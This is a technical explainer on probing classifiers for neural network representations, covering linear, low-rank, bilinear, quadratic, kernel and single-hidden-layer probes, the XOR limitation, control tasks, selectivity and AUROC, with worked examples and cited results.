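# Probes between linear maps and deep classifiers: low-rank, bilinear, quadratic, kernel and single-hidden-layer families

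## What a linear probe cannot express, and the families that can

A neural network computes many intermediate lists of numbers between its input and its output. A language model computes one list for every token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer, and many vision models do the same for every patch of an image. Researchers call each list a *representation*, written h, of a token, a patch or a whole input at a given layer. It is a vector with d coordinates, where d is 768 in the language model BERT-base. The coordinates aren't labeled, so to find out what information they hold, researchers train a *probe*, a small supervised model that predicts a chosen property from h alone, such as whether a word is a noun. Training changes the probe's parameters but leaves the large model frozen.

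The simplest common choice is the *linear probe*, whose score is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, s = wᵀh + b. In a made-up example with three coordinates, a probe for nouns has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and constant b = −0.5. If the model represents "river" as (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts into a probability of 0.79. If it represents "arrive" as (0.1, 0.8, 0.6), the score is −0.8 and the probability of being a noun is 0.31. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labelled examples as well as possible. Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score of every word, whatever the other two coordinates are, and the limits of linear probes come from this independence.

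The name "probe" dates from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which fitted softmax(Wh + b), with one score per class, at each layer of image classifiers. It compared the probes to thermometers because they measure a model without disturbing it. In the classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 on the raw image to 0.31 at the last block. A deeper layer can never hold more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, so the error fell because the class became easier to extract with a weighted sum. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general practice to studies of word vectors from 2015. Small neural networks served as probes alongside linear ones almost from the start, and work on restricted nonlinear families followed from 2019. Linear probes remain in use, and *Building Production-Ready Probes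 For Gemini* (2026) takes one, averaged over the tokens of an input, as a baseline.

### Four points that no weighted sum separates

A probe family's *function class* is the set of all functions it can produce as its parameters vary. For a linear probe with a yes-or-no target, these are the functions that split the representation space in two along a flat boundary. A target defined on just four points can fall outside this class. Suppose h encodes two features, a and b, each either −1 or +1; a might record whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and b the same for its verb. The target is whether the two agree.

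| a | b | a = b? | Linear score | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | u + v + c | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −u − v + c | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | u − v + c | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −u + v + c | −1 |

A working probe would score both "yes" rows above zero and both "no" rows below it. The two "yes" scores add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive, but the two "no" scores also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative. No choice of weights can therefore work, whereas the single product ab separates the rows without any fitting. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem with the labels swapped, since XOR is true when the features differ. Flipping the sign of the score turns one target into the other. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021), which proposes new nonlinear units for neural networks, cites Minsky and Papert's 1969 work for the point that a single layer cannot solve XOR.

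A linear probe can still get three of the four points right, for instance with the score a + b − 1. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, does not find that solution. It minimises a loss that penalises confident mistakes. If the four points are equally common, the gradient of this loss is zero when all weights are zero, and because the loss is convex, no other weights give a lower loss. The fitted probe therefore gives every point a probability of one half.

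In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ran a version of this experiment. They mapped a and b into a 64-dimensional space with a random linear map plus a shift, so each feature was still linearly readable but did not align with any single coordinate. Over five random seeds, a linear probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, and a probe with all pairwise products reached 1.000. If the linear probe was trained with the usual logistic loss, only half of that gap is due to the function class, because some linear probe would have scored 0.75. The other half is due to the loss, because minimizing it leads to a different linear probe.

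The proof also assumes that the representation encodes a and b and nothing else useful. If the model has computed ab and stored it along a third direction, a linear probe can read it. In a toy network from *Compressed Computation* (2025), the same neurons support linear readouts of a feature and of its XOR with another feature, but the XOR readout needs weights of up to 40/3, while the plain feature needs at most 4. A training procedure that penalises large weights will therefore tend to favour the plain feature. So a linear probe's failure on an XOR target depends on both the probe and the representation, and sometimes on the weight penalty.

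A linear probe's accuracy also depends on how the labels are defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a 2023 study of a small language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached 62–75% accuracy. When the stones were instead labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. For an occupied square, colour is the product of two ±1 features, whose stone it is and which colour is to move, so labelling by colour had turned a linear target into an XOR.

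### The families and what each one adds

The table gives parameter counts for a single score, except in the low-rank row, which is for several outputs because restricting rank only makes sense with more than one.

| Family | Score | Vectors in | Parameters at d = 768 | Simplest target it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | wᵀh + b | one | 769 | the starting point: a alone |
| Low-rank linear | LRh + b | one | 8,175 for 45 outputs at rank 10 (34,605 unrestricted) | none; it removes some |
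| Bilinear | hᵢᵀA hⱼ | two | 589,824 (15,360 at rank 10) | ab, with a in one vector and b in the other |
| Structural | ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² | two | 589,824 (7,680 at rank 10) | whether two vectors differ in a feature, and by how much |
| Full quadratic | hᵀWh + wᵀh + b | one | 296,065 | ab within one vector |
| Quadratic of CP rank R | Σ αᵣ(uᵣᵀh)(vᵣᵀh) + wᵀh + b | one | 2,306 at R = 1 | ab within one vector |
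| RBF kernel | Σ αₙ exp(−‖h − hₙ‖²/2σ²) + b | one | one per training example, plus b | a bounded region around a point |
| Single hidden layer | w₂ᵀg(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ | one, or two joined end to end | 1,541 with 2 units; 77,001 with 100 | ab, from two units |

*Low-rank* probes matter when there are many outputs, such as scores for 45 part-of-speech tags. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) replaces the weight matrix with a product LR, where R maps h to r numbers and L turns those into scores. The *rank* r is the number of independent directions the probe can use. Two representations that differ only outside those directions get identical scores. The probe is still linear, so it cannot compute XOR at any rank.

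A *bilinear* probe takes two vectors, for instance the representations of a subject and a verb, and its score is linear in each when the other is fixed. If a is a feature in the first vector and b is a feature in the second, a single nonzero entry in the probe's matrix A gives the product ab. A linear probe on the two concatenated vectors cannot express this product, because its score is uᵀhᵢ + vᵀhⱼ, a sum of separate contributions from each vector. The *structural* probe, designed for distances in syntax trees, also takes two vectors but works on their difference. For ±1 features, (aᵢ − aⱼ)² equals 2 − 2aᵢaⱼ, which contains the same kind of product and is 0 when the features match and 4 when they differ.

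*Quadratic* probes multiply pairs of coordinates from a single vector. A full quadratic probe has a coefficient for every pair, and the number of coefficients grows quickly with degree. By Lee and Kondor's formula, a complete polynomial probe at d = 768 needs 296,065 coefficients at degree 2 and 76,088,705 at degree 3. Limiting the *CP rank* reduces this number. The CP rank is the number of terms in the sum, where each term is a product of linear scores. XOR needs one term. No quadratic probe of any rank can compute parity over three features, abc, for much the same reason that no linear probe can compute ab.

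The last two families do not multiply features explicitly. A *kernel* is a similarity function that equals an inner product after some fixed transformation of the inputs, and the *RBF kernel* measures similarity by a bell curve around each training example. With weight +1 on the two "yes" points of the XOR table, −1 on the two "no" points, σ = 1 and b = 0, the score at (+1, +1) is 1 + 0.02 − 2 × 0.14, or about 0.75, and the score at (+1, −1) is about −0.75. A *single-hidden-layer* probe passes several linear scores through a nonlinear function g before adding them. The usual g is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Two such units compute ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b), which is the absolute value of a + b. This is 2 when the features agree and 0 when they do not, so a threshold at 1 separates the two classes.

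These solutions give the same results on the four points but can differ elsewhere. At a = 3, b = −1, the product is negative, so the quadratic probe still classifies the signs as different. The two-unit network outputs 2, which is above its threshold, so it classifies them as the same. *Logical Activation Functions* describes the ReLU solution as a stripe that joins two of the regions and fails outside the range of the training data. A probe's success on the examples tested therefore does not show which nonlinear rule it has learned.

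Papers use these names differently. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) calls the score zᵀ(AᵀA)z "low-rank bilinear", but in the table's terms it is a quadratic probe because the same vector z enters twice. The number of distinct input vectors is a safer guide than the name.

### Why the families do not form a ladder

Not every family in the table contains the one before it. Low-rank probes can express only some of the functions in the linear class. A pure quadratic form, hᵀWh with no linear part, always gives h and −h the same score, so if h is just (a, b), the probe solves XOR but cannot distinguish a = +1 from a = −1. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by writing their polynomial probe as a linear probe plus higher-degree terms, so cutting it off after degree 1 returns the linear probe exactly. Complete polynomial families are nested by degree, and Lee and Kondor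 prove that they are the only finite-dimensional families of scores that remain unchanged under every invertible linear change of coordinates plus a shift.

Parameter counts are also a poor guide to expressive power. A quadratic probe with one product term solves XOR with 2,306 parameters, while a 45-output linear probe with 34,605 does not. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) compares two probes on a 64-square board. The ordinary linear probe learns a separate weight vector for each combination of square and state, with three states per square, and uses 98,304 parameters. The other probe learns a short vector for each square and each state, plus a shared map between these vectors and the representation, and reaches the same 99% with 56,582. This shared structure constrains its weights, whereas the ordinary probe can set each weight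 vector independently. The second probe is called bilinear because it multiplies square vectors by state vectors, not because it multiplies components of the representation together.

A larger function class also doesn't guarantee better results on new data. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, logistic regression on bag-of-words vectors (which record only the words that occur) scored +0.359 on the study's measure for spatial relations. A network with two hidden layers scored about +0.218 on the same vectors. A ReLU network can represent any linear score, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so the lower score must come from fitting so many parameters to a limited sample, not from the function class.

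### The dilemma behind intermediate families

Hewitt and Liang argue that if a representation preserves its input without loss, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples. Such a probe would also succeed on the raw words, so its success at the eighth layer reveals nothing particular about that layer. A linear probe avoids this problem, but it can make a property seem absent when the model stores that property as a relation between two features.

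Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov reports that some favour linear probes for their simplicity, and that Pimentel and colleagues argue the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. The two sides are largely answering different questions, one about the form of the information and the other about its amount. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that when only a complex probe succeeds, the model may encode the property in a nonlinear form, or the probe may be computing it from other features. The survey advises starting with simple probes and being cautious when only a nonlinear probe succeeds.

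The quadratic probe read equality perfectly from Lee and Kondor's synthetic vectors, but the vectors only encoded a and b, and the probe did the multiplication needed to compare them. Success with an intermediate family, unlike success with a large network, limits how much of the computation the probe can have done. If one product of two linear scores is enough, the representation must supply both factors in linearly readable form, and the probe adds only one multiplication.

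### Control tasks, selectivity and AUROC

Hewitt and Liang introduced the *control task* to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. It has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) gets one fixed tag, chosen at random from the 45. If "river" gets tag 17, then tag 17 is the right answer for "river" in every sentence, in training and in testing. Grammar doesn't help, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. For finding each word's parent in a syntax tree, each word type gets one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe cannot memorise words it has never seen, so its accuracy ceiling is the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

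*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on its control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task has a selectivity of 25 points. A low value means that the probe could have reached its accuracy by memorising words, though it doesn't show that it did. Belinkov points out that the method suits properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences.

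Unlike accuracy, *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where one sets the threshold between "yes" and "no". It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. On the four XOR points, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, including the one that classifies three of them correctly. Without the constant, which doesn't affect the ranking, the "yes" points score u + v and −(u + v), and the "no" points score u − v and −(u − v). Each pair in which the positive scores higher is therefore matched by a pair with both signs reversed, in which it scores lower.

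## Limiting rank and hidden width

An ordinary linear probe for 45 part-of-speech tags computes 45 scores, each with its own weight vector. These vectors are the rows of a 45 × d matrix A. Hewitt and Liang limit the rank of A by writing it as A = LR and training the factors L and R instead, where L is 45 × r and R is r × d. All 45 scores, Lz + b, then depend on the same r numbers, z = Rh.

For k classes, A has kd weights, while L and R together have r(d + k). With d = 768 and k = 45, A has 34,560 weights, and the two factors have 8,130 at rank 10 but more than A by rank 43. For any invertible r × r matrix M, replacing R with MR and L with LM⁻¹ leaves every score unchanged, so a rank-10 matrix of this size has 8,030 free parameters, 100 fewer than the weights in L and R. The scores therefore determine only the space that the rows of R span, and a single row means little by itself.

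A low rank does not limit the number of classes a probe can distinguish. At rank 1, z is a single number, and the score of class k could be kz − k²/2. This equals z²/2 − (z − k)²/2, so the class whose number is nearest to z scores highest. At z = 2.8, classes 1 to 4 score 2.3, 3.6, 3.9 and 3.2, and class 3 wins. A rank-1 probe can therefore distinguish all 45 tags if they lie in order along one direction of the representation. At rank 2, the tags need separate regions of a plane, which is a weaker requirement, and each further dimension relaxes it more.

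### Where a rank limit has an effect

With two classes, a rank limit on a linear probe has no effect, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, (w₁ − w₂)ᵀh plus a constant, which varies with h along a single direction. More generally, adding the same vector to every row of A changes no probability, so k classes never need more than k − 1 directions. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which introduces the probing software Probe-Ably, recommends rank as a measure of complexity only for tasks with many labels. It usually uses the nuclear norm, the sum of A's singular values. These values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Penalising their sum shrinks the weaker directions gradually, whereas the factorization imposes a hard limit on rank.

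A bilinear probe's matrix is d × d however few classes there are, so with d = 768, even a probe that answers a yes-or-no question about two vectors can use up to 768 directions. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tries two ways of limiting the rank of such a probe. One version has a full matrix and a weight penalty that favours low rank, and the other fixes the rank by factoring the matrix.

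Products of coordinates within one vector raise the same problem. In *WAQS* (2026), a method for probing and steering language models, a full quadratic matrix at d = 4,096 would have 16.8 million entries. The method substitutes ½(UVᵀ + VUᵀ), where U and V have 4, 8 or 16 columns each. With 16 columns this takes 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the full number. The matrix can still have rank 32, since each of the two terms contributes up to 16. (The CP rank of a polynomial counts something else, its product terms.)

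Linear probes for many related targets can have a low or high rank. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) stacked the weight vectors of separate probes for different kinds of harmful content. At every layer but the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the sum of squared singular values. For the Othello board, the rank is high. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* took a trained linear probe with 192 rows, for 64 squares with three states each, and kept only its strongest directions. Accuracy was 85% with 80 directions and returned to 99% with 120. Three states need two directions, so the whole board needs at most 128, only slightly more than 120. The paper reduced the rank after training, so a probe trained at rank 80 might do better. The paper's factored probe, which is as accurate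 as the full linear one, compresses h to 104 numbers.

### Hidden width does two jobs

A single-hidden-layer probe of width r computes Lg(Rh + c) + b. Without the nonlinear function g, this would be the low-rank linear probe. Even with g, the output depends on at most r directions of h, because R has r rows. At d = 768, with 45 outputs, a probe of width 10 has 8,185 parameters, ten more than the rank-10 linear probe. A probe of width 1,000, Hewitt and Liang's default, has 814,045.

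Width also sets the number of nonlinear units, and so how complex the class boundaries can be. One could separate the two effects by limiting the rank of R while keeping many units. Hewitt and Liang considered this but varied the width instead, reasoning that anyone who trains such a network has to choose a width anyway. Unlike rank in a linear probe, width matters even with two classes. For example, the probe needs two ReLU units to solve the four-point XOR problem.

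### Tagging words and finding their heads in ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested these limits on ELMo, a 2018 language model that builds a vector for each word from its characters and then passes the sentence through two recurrent layers in both directions. They used a version trained on 5.5 billion words and mostly probed its first recurrent layer. The labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-annotated grammar. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences and reported accuracy on the treebank's development set.

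One task was to tag each word with its part of speech, and the other was to find its head, the word's parent in the syntax tree. For the tagging control, Hewitt and Liang drew random tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that always guessing a common tag would be about equally accurate on the real and control tasks. The control for finding heads used the three attachment rules with equal probability, because the number of possible heads depends on sentence length and these rules work at any length. The predicted heads did not have to form a tree, and the scoring left out the root.

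For tagging, Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with networks of one and two hidden layers (MLP-1 and MLP-2). For heads, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores the word against every word in its sentence and uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. They tried ranks and widths of 2, 4, 10 and 45 for tagging and of 5, 10, 50 and 100 for heads, against a default of 1,000. The default doesn't limit the linear tagger, because its matrix has 45 rows and so cannot have a rank above 45. They also varied weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (randomly zeroing inputs or hidden units during training), the number of training sentences and the number of training steps.

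| Task | Probe | Setting | Accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags | MLP-1 | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | MLP-1 | width 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Heads | Bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads | Bilinear | dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Heads | Bilinear | weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
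| Heads | MLP-1 | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads | MLP-1 | weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Heads | MLP-2 | width 50 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The paper's text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, but its results table lists that number for the probe with dropout.

Limiting the linear tagger to rank 10 lowers real accuracy by 0.2 points and control accuracy by 7.2 points. Real accuracy falls less because words with the same tag already have similar representations, so a few directions are enough to separate the tags. Random tags have no such pattern, so the probe has to separate each word type from neighbours with different labels. Limiting the network to width 10 lowers real accuracy even less, but lowers control accuracy by 12.2 points. The network still memorises nearly 17 points more of the random labels than the rank-10 linear probe does. If its width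 is 10, as given in the caption of the results table, the two probes have the same number of directions and almost the same number of weights, so the extra memorisation comes from the nonlinearity. However, a sentence in the text gives the chosen width as 45.

There is less evidence about rank for predicting heads. Hewitt and Liang chose weight decay for the bilinear probe and MLP-1, and limited hidden width only for MLP-2. They note that the most accurate probes on this task are networks, and infer that a bilinear function cannot access some syntactic information. MLP-1 leads the bilinear probe by 3.3 points with default settings, but falls half a point behind with the weight decay they chose for each. MLP-2 still leads the bilinear probe by 1.8 points, with a control accuracy of 89.8. Small gaps deserve caution here because a second table in the paper lists the same default bilinear probe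 at 89.7 instead of 89.0.

Ten linear taggers also made different mistakes from ten MLP-1 taggers. The MLP-1 taggers were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detects two signals, a plural ending and a proper name, and combines them into a tag that the representation does not support. In a companion post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt calls this the probe confounder problem.

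Linear probes have remained more selective on newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared them with networks of 64 hidden units on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. On average the linear probes were more selective, both for inflection (such as plural or past tense) and for a word's dictionary form. For inflection, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. For the dictionary form it stayed near zero, although linear probes on English reached accuracies of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers. This is partly a result of the test's design, because a word's dictionary form depends mostly on which word it is, so the real task requires much the same skill as the control task.

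### Few directions are enough, but for what?

A rank-10 probe on ELMo's first layer tags 97.0% of words correctly, so ten directions in that layer are enough to recover almost everything that an unrestricted linear probe can. A full-rank linear probe would not have revealed this fact about how the representation arranges the tags. The result does not imply that the ten directions encode grammar.

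They may encode which word it is. One example is a one-hot code, a vector with one coordinate per word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the current word and 0 elsewhere. A rank-1 probe on this code can set z separately for each word. With the nearest-number scores from the start of this section, it can therefore give each training word any tag, and so solve the tagging control task perfectly for every word it has seen. How much a rank limit restricts memorisation therefore depends on the representation.

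In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained 50 linear probes with a rank limit and 50 with a nuclear-norm penalty for each language, task and representation, then compared the best accuracy at each level of complexity. Among the simplest probes, one-hot codes gave the best accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText (word vectors that ignore context) beat BERT at every value of the nuclear norm. A lookup table built from the training data tags 86% of English words correctly. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging is too easy to reveal much about context. For full dependency parsing in English, they measured complexity by a probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels. On a summary of the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and one-hot codes 0.32.

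Low rank is not a sign of training either. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used the representations of language models to predict brain recordings of people listening to stories or watching a film. They first fitted a linear map with no limit on its rank and a penalty on large weights. They then took the r strongest patterns in its predictions, found the directions of h that produce them, and refitted the map on those directions alone. Between 1% and 3% of the dimensions were enough to recover the full accuracy. For electrode recordings made during a podcast, this was about 20 directions on average. The models included a GPT-2 with random weights. The low rank may also come partly from the brain data, because neighbouring electrodes record overlapping signals, and a linear map to a few independent signals needs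 only a few directions.

In the same experiment, principal component analysis, which picks directions by variance alone, generally needed hundreds of dimensions to match the accuracy of those few dozen. The useful directions are therefore not simply the ones along which h varies most. Compressing h by variance before training a probe can discard useful information that a factorization trained on the labels can keep.

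A low-rank probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the directions the probe found, or even that only those directions carry the information. In an example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a model stores a binary property y twice, as h = (y, y), and a rank-1 probe reads the first coordinate and is always right. Deleting that coordinate makes this probe useless, but a new probe can read y just as well from the second coordinate, which may be the one the model was using.

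Small sequence models behave similarly. In one that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the probe's direction and refitting left accuracy at 1.000. In another that tracks whether a string has an odd number of ones, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after refitting. Refitting still worked when Jiang deleted every direction that the original probe used. The rank of a successful probe is thus an upper bound on how many directions suffice, but it is little guide to how many carry the information. The harmfulness probes show the same redundancy, since a second set, trained on hidden states with the first set's directions removed, again had weight vectors that lay mostly along one direction.

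### Random labels can be readable too

Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe, because a representation that makes a word easy to identify also makes its random label easy to learn. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task, since no model could have learned the random labels in advance. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this on GPT-2 by replacing the model's weights with random ones, which should leave control accuracy unchanged if it depended only on the probe. Accuracy fell from 69.58% to 45.71% for a probe with two hidden layers, and from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear probe.

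Hewitt and Liang's own results show the same dependence. Their linear tagger's control accuracy, calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy, is 71.2% on ELMo's first recurrent layer, 65.2% on its second, and 75.7% on a version whose recurrent layers were never trained. Random labels are thus easier to learn from the untrained network, whereas in GPT-2 they were harder, probably because the untrained ELMo kept its trained word vectors and the reset GPT-2 did not. Hewitt and Liang use the difference between the two trained layers to question the first layer's slightly better tagging accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), which they point out may only reflect easier access to word identity.

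The objection mostly doesn't affect comparisons between two probes on the same representation, since word identity is equally available to both. It is more serious for anyone who treats selectivity as a property of the probe alone. Li and colleagues test a method that trains a short prefix of artificial tokens and reads the answer from GPT-2's own output. It ranks last of their three methods by selectivity, at 19.80 points, against 24.43 for the network and 40.81 for the linear probe. Yet it also learns the least on its own, as measured by accuracy on the randomly reset model. There it tags 13.14% of words correctly, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the network and the linear probe reach 47.89% and 38.84%. The linear probe and the network also differ in their inputs (the last layer for one, a learned mixture of layers for the other), so the gap between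 them is not due to function class alone.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the distinction between extracting a property and learning the task, since they only want to estimate how much information h holds. Their alternative control keeps the true labels and replaces h with a vector that depends only on the word type, so any remaining advantage of h must come from context. For part-of-speech tags, BERT beat this control in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found high agreement between the two criteria when selecting probes for tagging in English, French and Spanish.

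Random labels assigned by word type are also a poor control for some tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two syntactic properties, the length of a word's link to its head and its depth in the tree. Both depend more on the sentence than on the word, so the fixed random labels are easier to predict than the true values. For properties of word sequences in the same study, no sequence appears in both training and test data. The control probe then does worse than predicting the average, so selectivity is higher than the real score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, omits the control task because all of its test words are new and memorising words would not help.

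Ordinary test data can reveal some memorisation without a control task. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 426 of the 591 probes that fitted their training set almost completely failed on new inputs. Control tasks are for the harder case, in which the test examples share a feature with the training examples that a probe could have memorised. That feature can be the word, but in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) it is the position in the reasoning chain. The paper probes hidden states from written-out reasoning for whether they lead to success. One of its controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so a control probe can learn only how often each position succeeds. All 50 of the main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

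## Bilinear probes for relations between two tokens

Many linguistic properties belong to pairs of words. For example, a verb agrees with one noun and not with another, and "animal" is a broader term for "cat" but not for "sofa". A linear probe for such a relation can be trained on the concatenated representations of the two words. Its score is u·hᵢ + v·hⱼ + b, where u and v are the weights for the two representations, so no term depends on both.

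### Why adding two scores fails

Such a probe fails on relations for the same reason that a linear probe fails on XOR. If it has to accept (cat, animal) and (sofa, furniture) but reject (cat, furniture) and (sofa, animal), the scores of the two true pairs always have the same sum as the scores of the two false pairs, so no threshold separates them. "Same" is the simplest such relation, since s(x, x) + s(y, y) always equals s(x, y) + s(y, x). A linear probe on the difference hⱼ − hᵢ also fails because it is the special case u = −v.

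The problem is worse when a softmax has to choose the syntactic head j of word i from all the words k in the sentence:

exp(u·hᵢ + v·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(u·hᵢ + v·hₖ) = exp(v·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(v·hₖ)

The factor exp(u·hᵢ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the probe predicts the same head for every word. In "The old dog chased a cat", "the" and "old" attach to "dog", "dog" and "cat" attach to "chased", and "a" attaches to "cat". Predicting one head for all five words gets at most two of them right.

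### What additive probes learn instead

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, examined this failure in word vectors that ignore context. They trained logistic regression and support vector machine (SVM) classifiers on five collections of word pairs, labelled for whether the first word entails the second, as "cat" entails "animal". When the pairs were split randomly into training and test sets, memorising the second word was often almost enough. On the BLESS collection, a classifier given only that word's identity reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.960, and adding the word vectors did not improve the score. They then split the vocabulary so that no test word had occurred in training.

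| Word pairs | Best trained classifier (F1) | Best using the second word only | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 |
| BLESS 2011 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 |
| Baroni 2012 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Turney 2014 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 |

In four of the five collections, ignoring the first word lowered performance by less than five points. Levy and colleagues also recombined the words of true test pairs into mismatches such as (banana, animal). Across all their classifiers, the rate of accepting mismatches was about 0.935 times the rate of accepting true pairs. The classifiers had mostly learned to detect whether the second word looks like a category name.

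Knowing which words are typical category names is useful, which helps explain why additive classifiers remained strong baselines. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, compared the learned weights for the broader word with the contexts in which words occur. The closest contexts were mostly of the form "animals such as cats", so the classifier was detecting words that writers often follow with examples. Splitting the vocabulary between training and test data doesn't remove this shortcut. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) gives the example of training on "device" and testing on "appliance", which are both typical category names and have similar vectors.

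*Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations* (2016) adds a hidden layer to the classifier so that the two words can interact. A quadratic kernel also lets them interact, although Levy and colleagues argue that polynomial kernels have the same flaw as the linear classifier. For a test pair (x, y) and a training pair (xₛ, yₛ), expanding (x·xₛ + y·yₛ)² gives the term 2(x·xₛ)(y·yₛ), which multiplies a factor containing x by one containing y. Some of Levy and colleagues' SVMs used this kernel, so where those failed, the cause was probably the vectors or the training data rather than the function class.

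Cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1, has no trained weights. With only a tuned threshold, it beat every trained classifier on two of the five collections. An additive probe is therefore too weak a baseline for a relational one. If a relational probe beats an additive probe, some interaction between the words helps, but the interaction may just be that related words have similar vectors. Before crediting a probe with finding a particular relation, one should check that it also beats cosine similarity. Cosine similarity did badly on BLESS, where many of the false pairs are also related, such as a thing and one of its parts. It also gives (cat, animal) and (animal, cat) the same score, so it can't detect the direction of a relation.

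### Multiplying the two representations

A bilinear probe gives a weight to every product of a coordinate of hᵢ and a coordinate of hⱼ:

hᵢᵀAhⱼ = Σₐ Σ_b A_ab hᵢ[a] hⱼ[b]

Suppose a model stores grammatical number in the first coordinate of a subject's vector and the second coordinate of a verb's, with plural positive in both. As made-up values, let "dogs" be (0.9, 0.4), "dog" (−0.8, 0.5), "bark" (0.3, 1.0) and "barks" (0.2, −1.1). The matrix A needs only one nonzero entry, A₁₂ = 1, so the probe multiplies the subject's first coordinate by the verb's second.

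| Subject | Verb | Agree? | Plain inner product | Bilinear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | bark | yes | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| dogs | barks | no | −0.26 | −0.99 |
| dog | bark | no | 0.26 | −0.80 |
| dog | barks | yes | −0.71 | 0.88 |

The bilinear score is positive exactly when the subject and verb agree in number. No threshold on the plain inner product separates the two classes, because the inner product multiplies matching coordinates and the model stores grammatical number in different coordinates for subjects and verbs. A softmax of the bilinear scores over the two verbs gives a probability of 0.87 for "bark" after "dogs" and 0.84 for "barks" after "dog".

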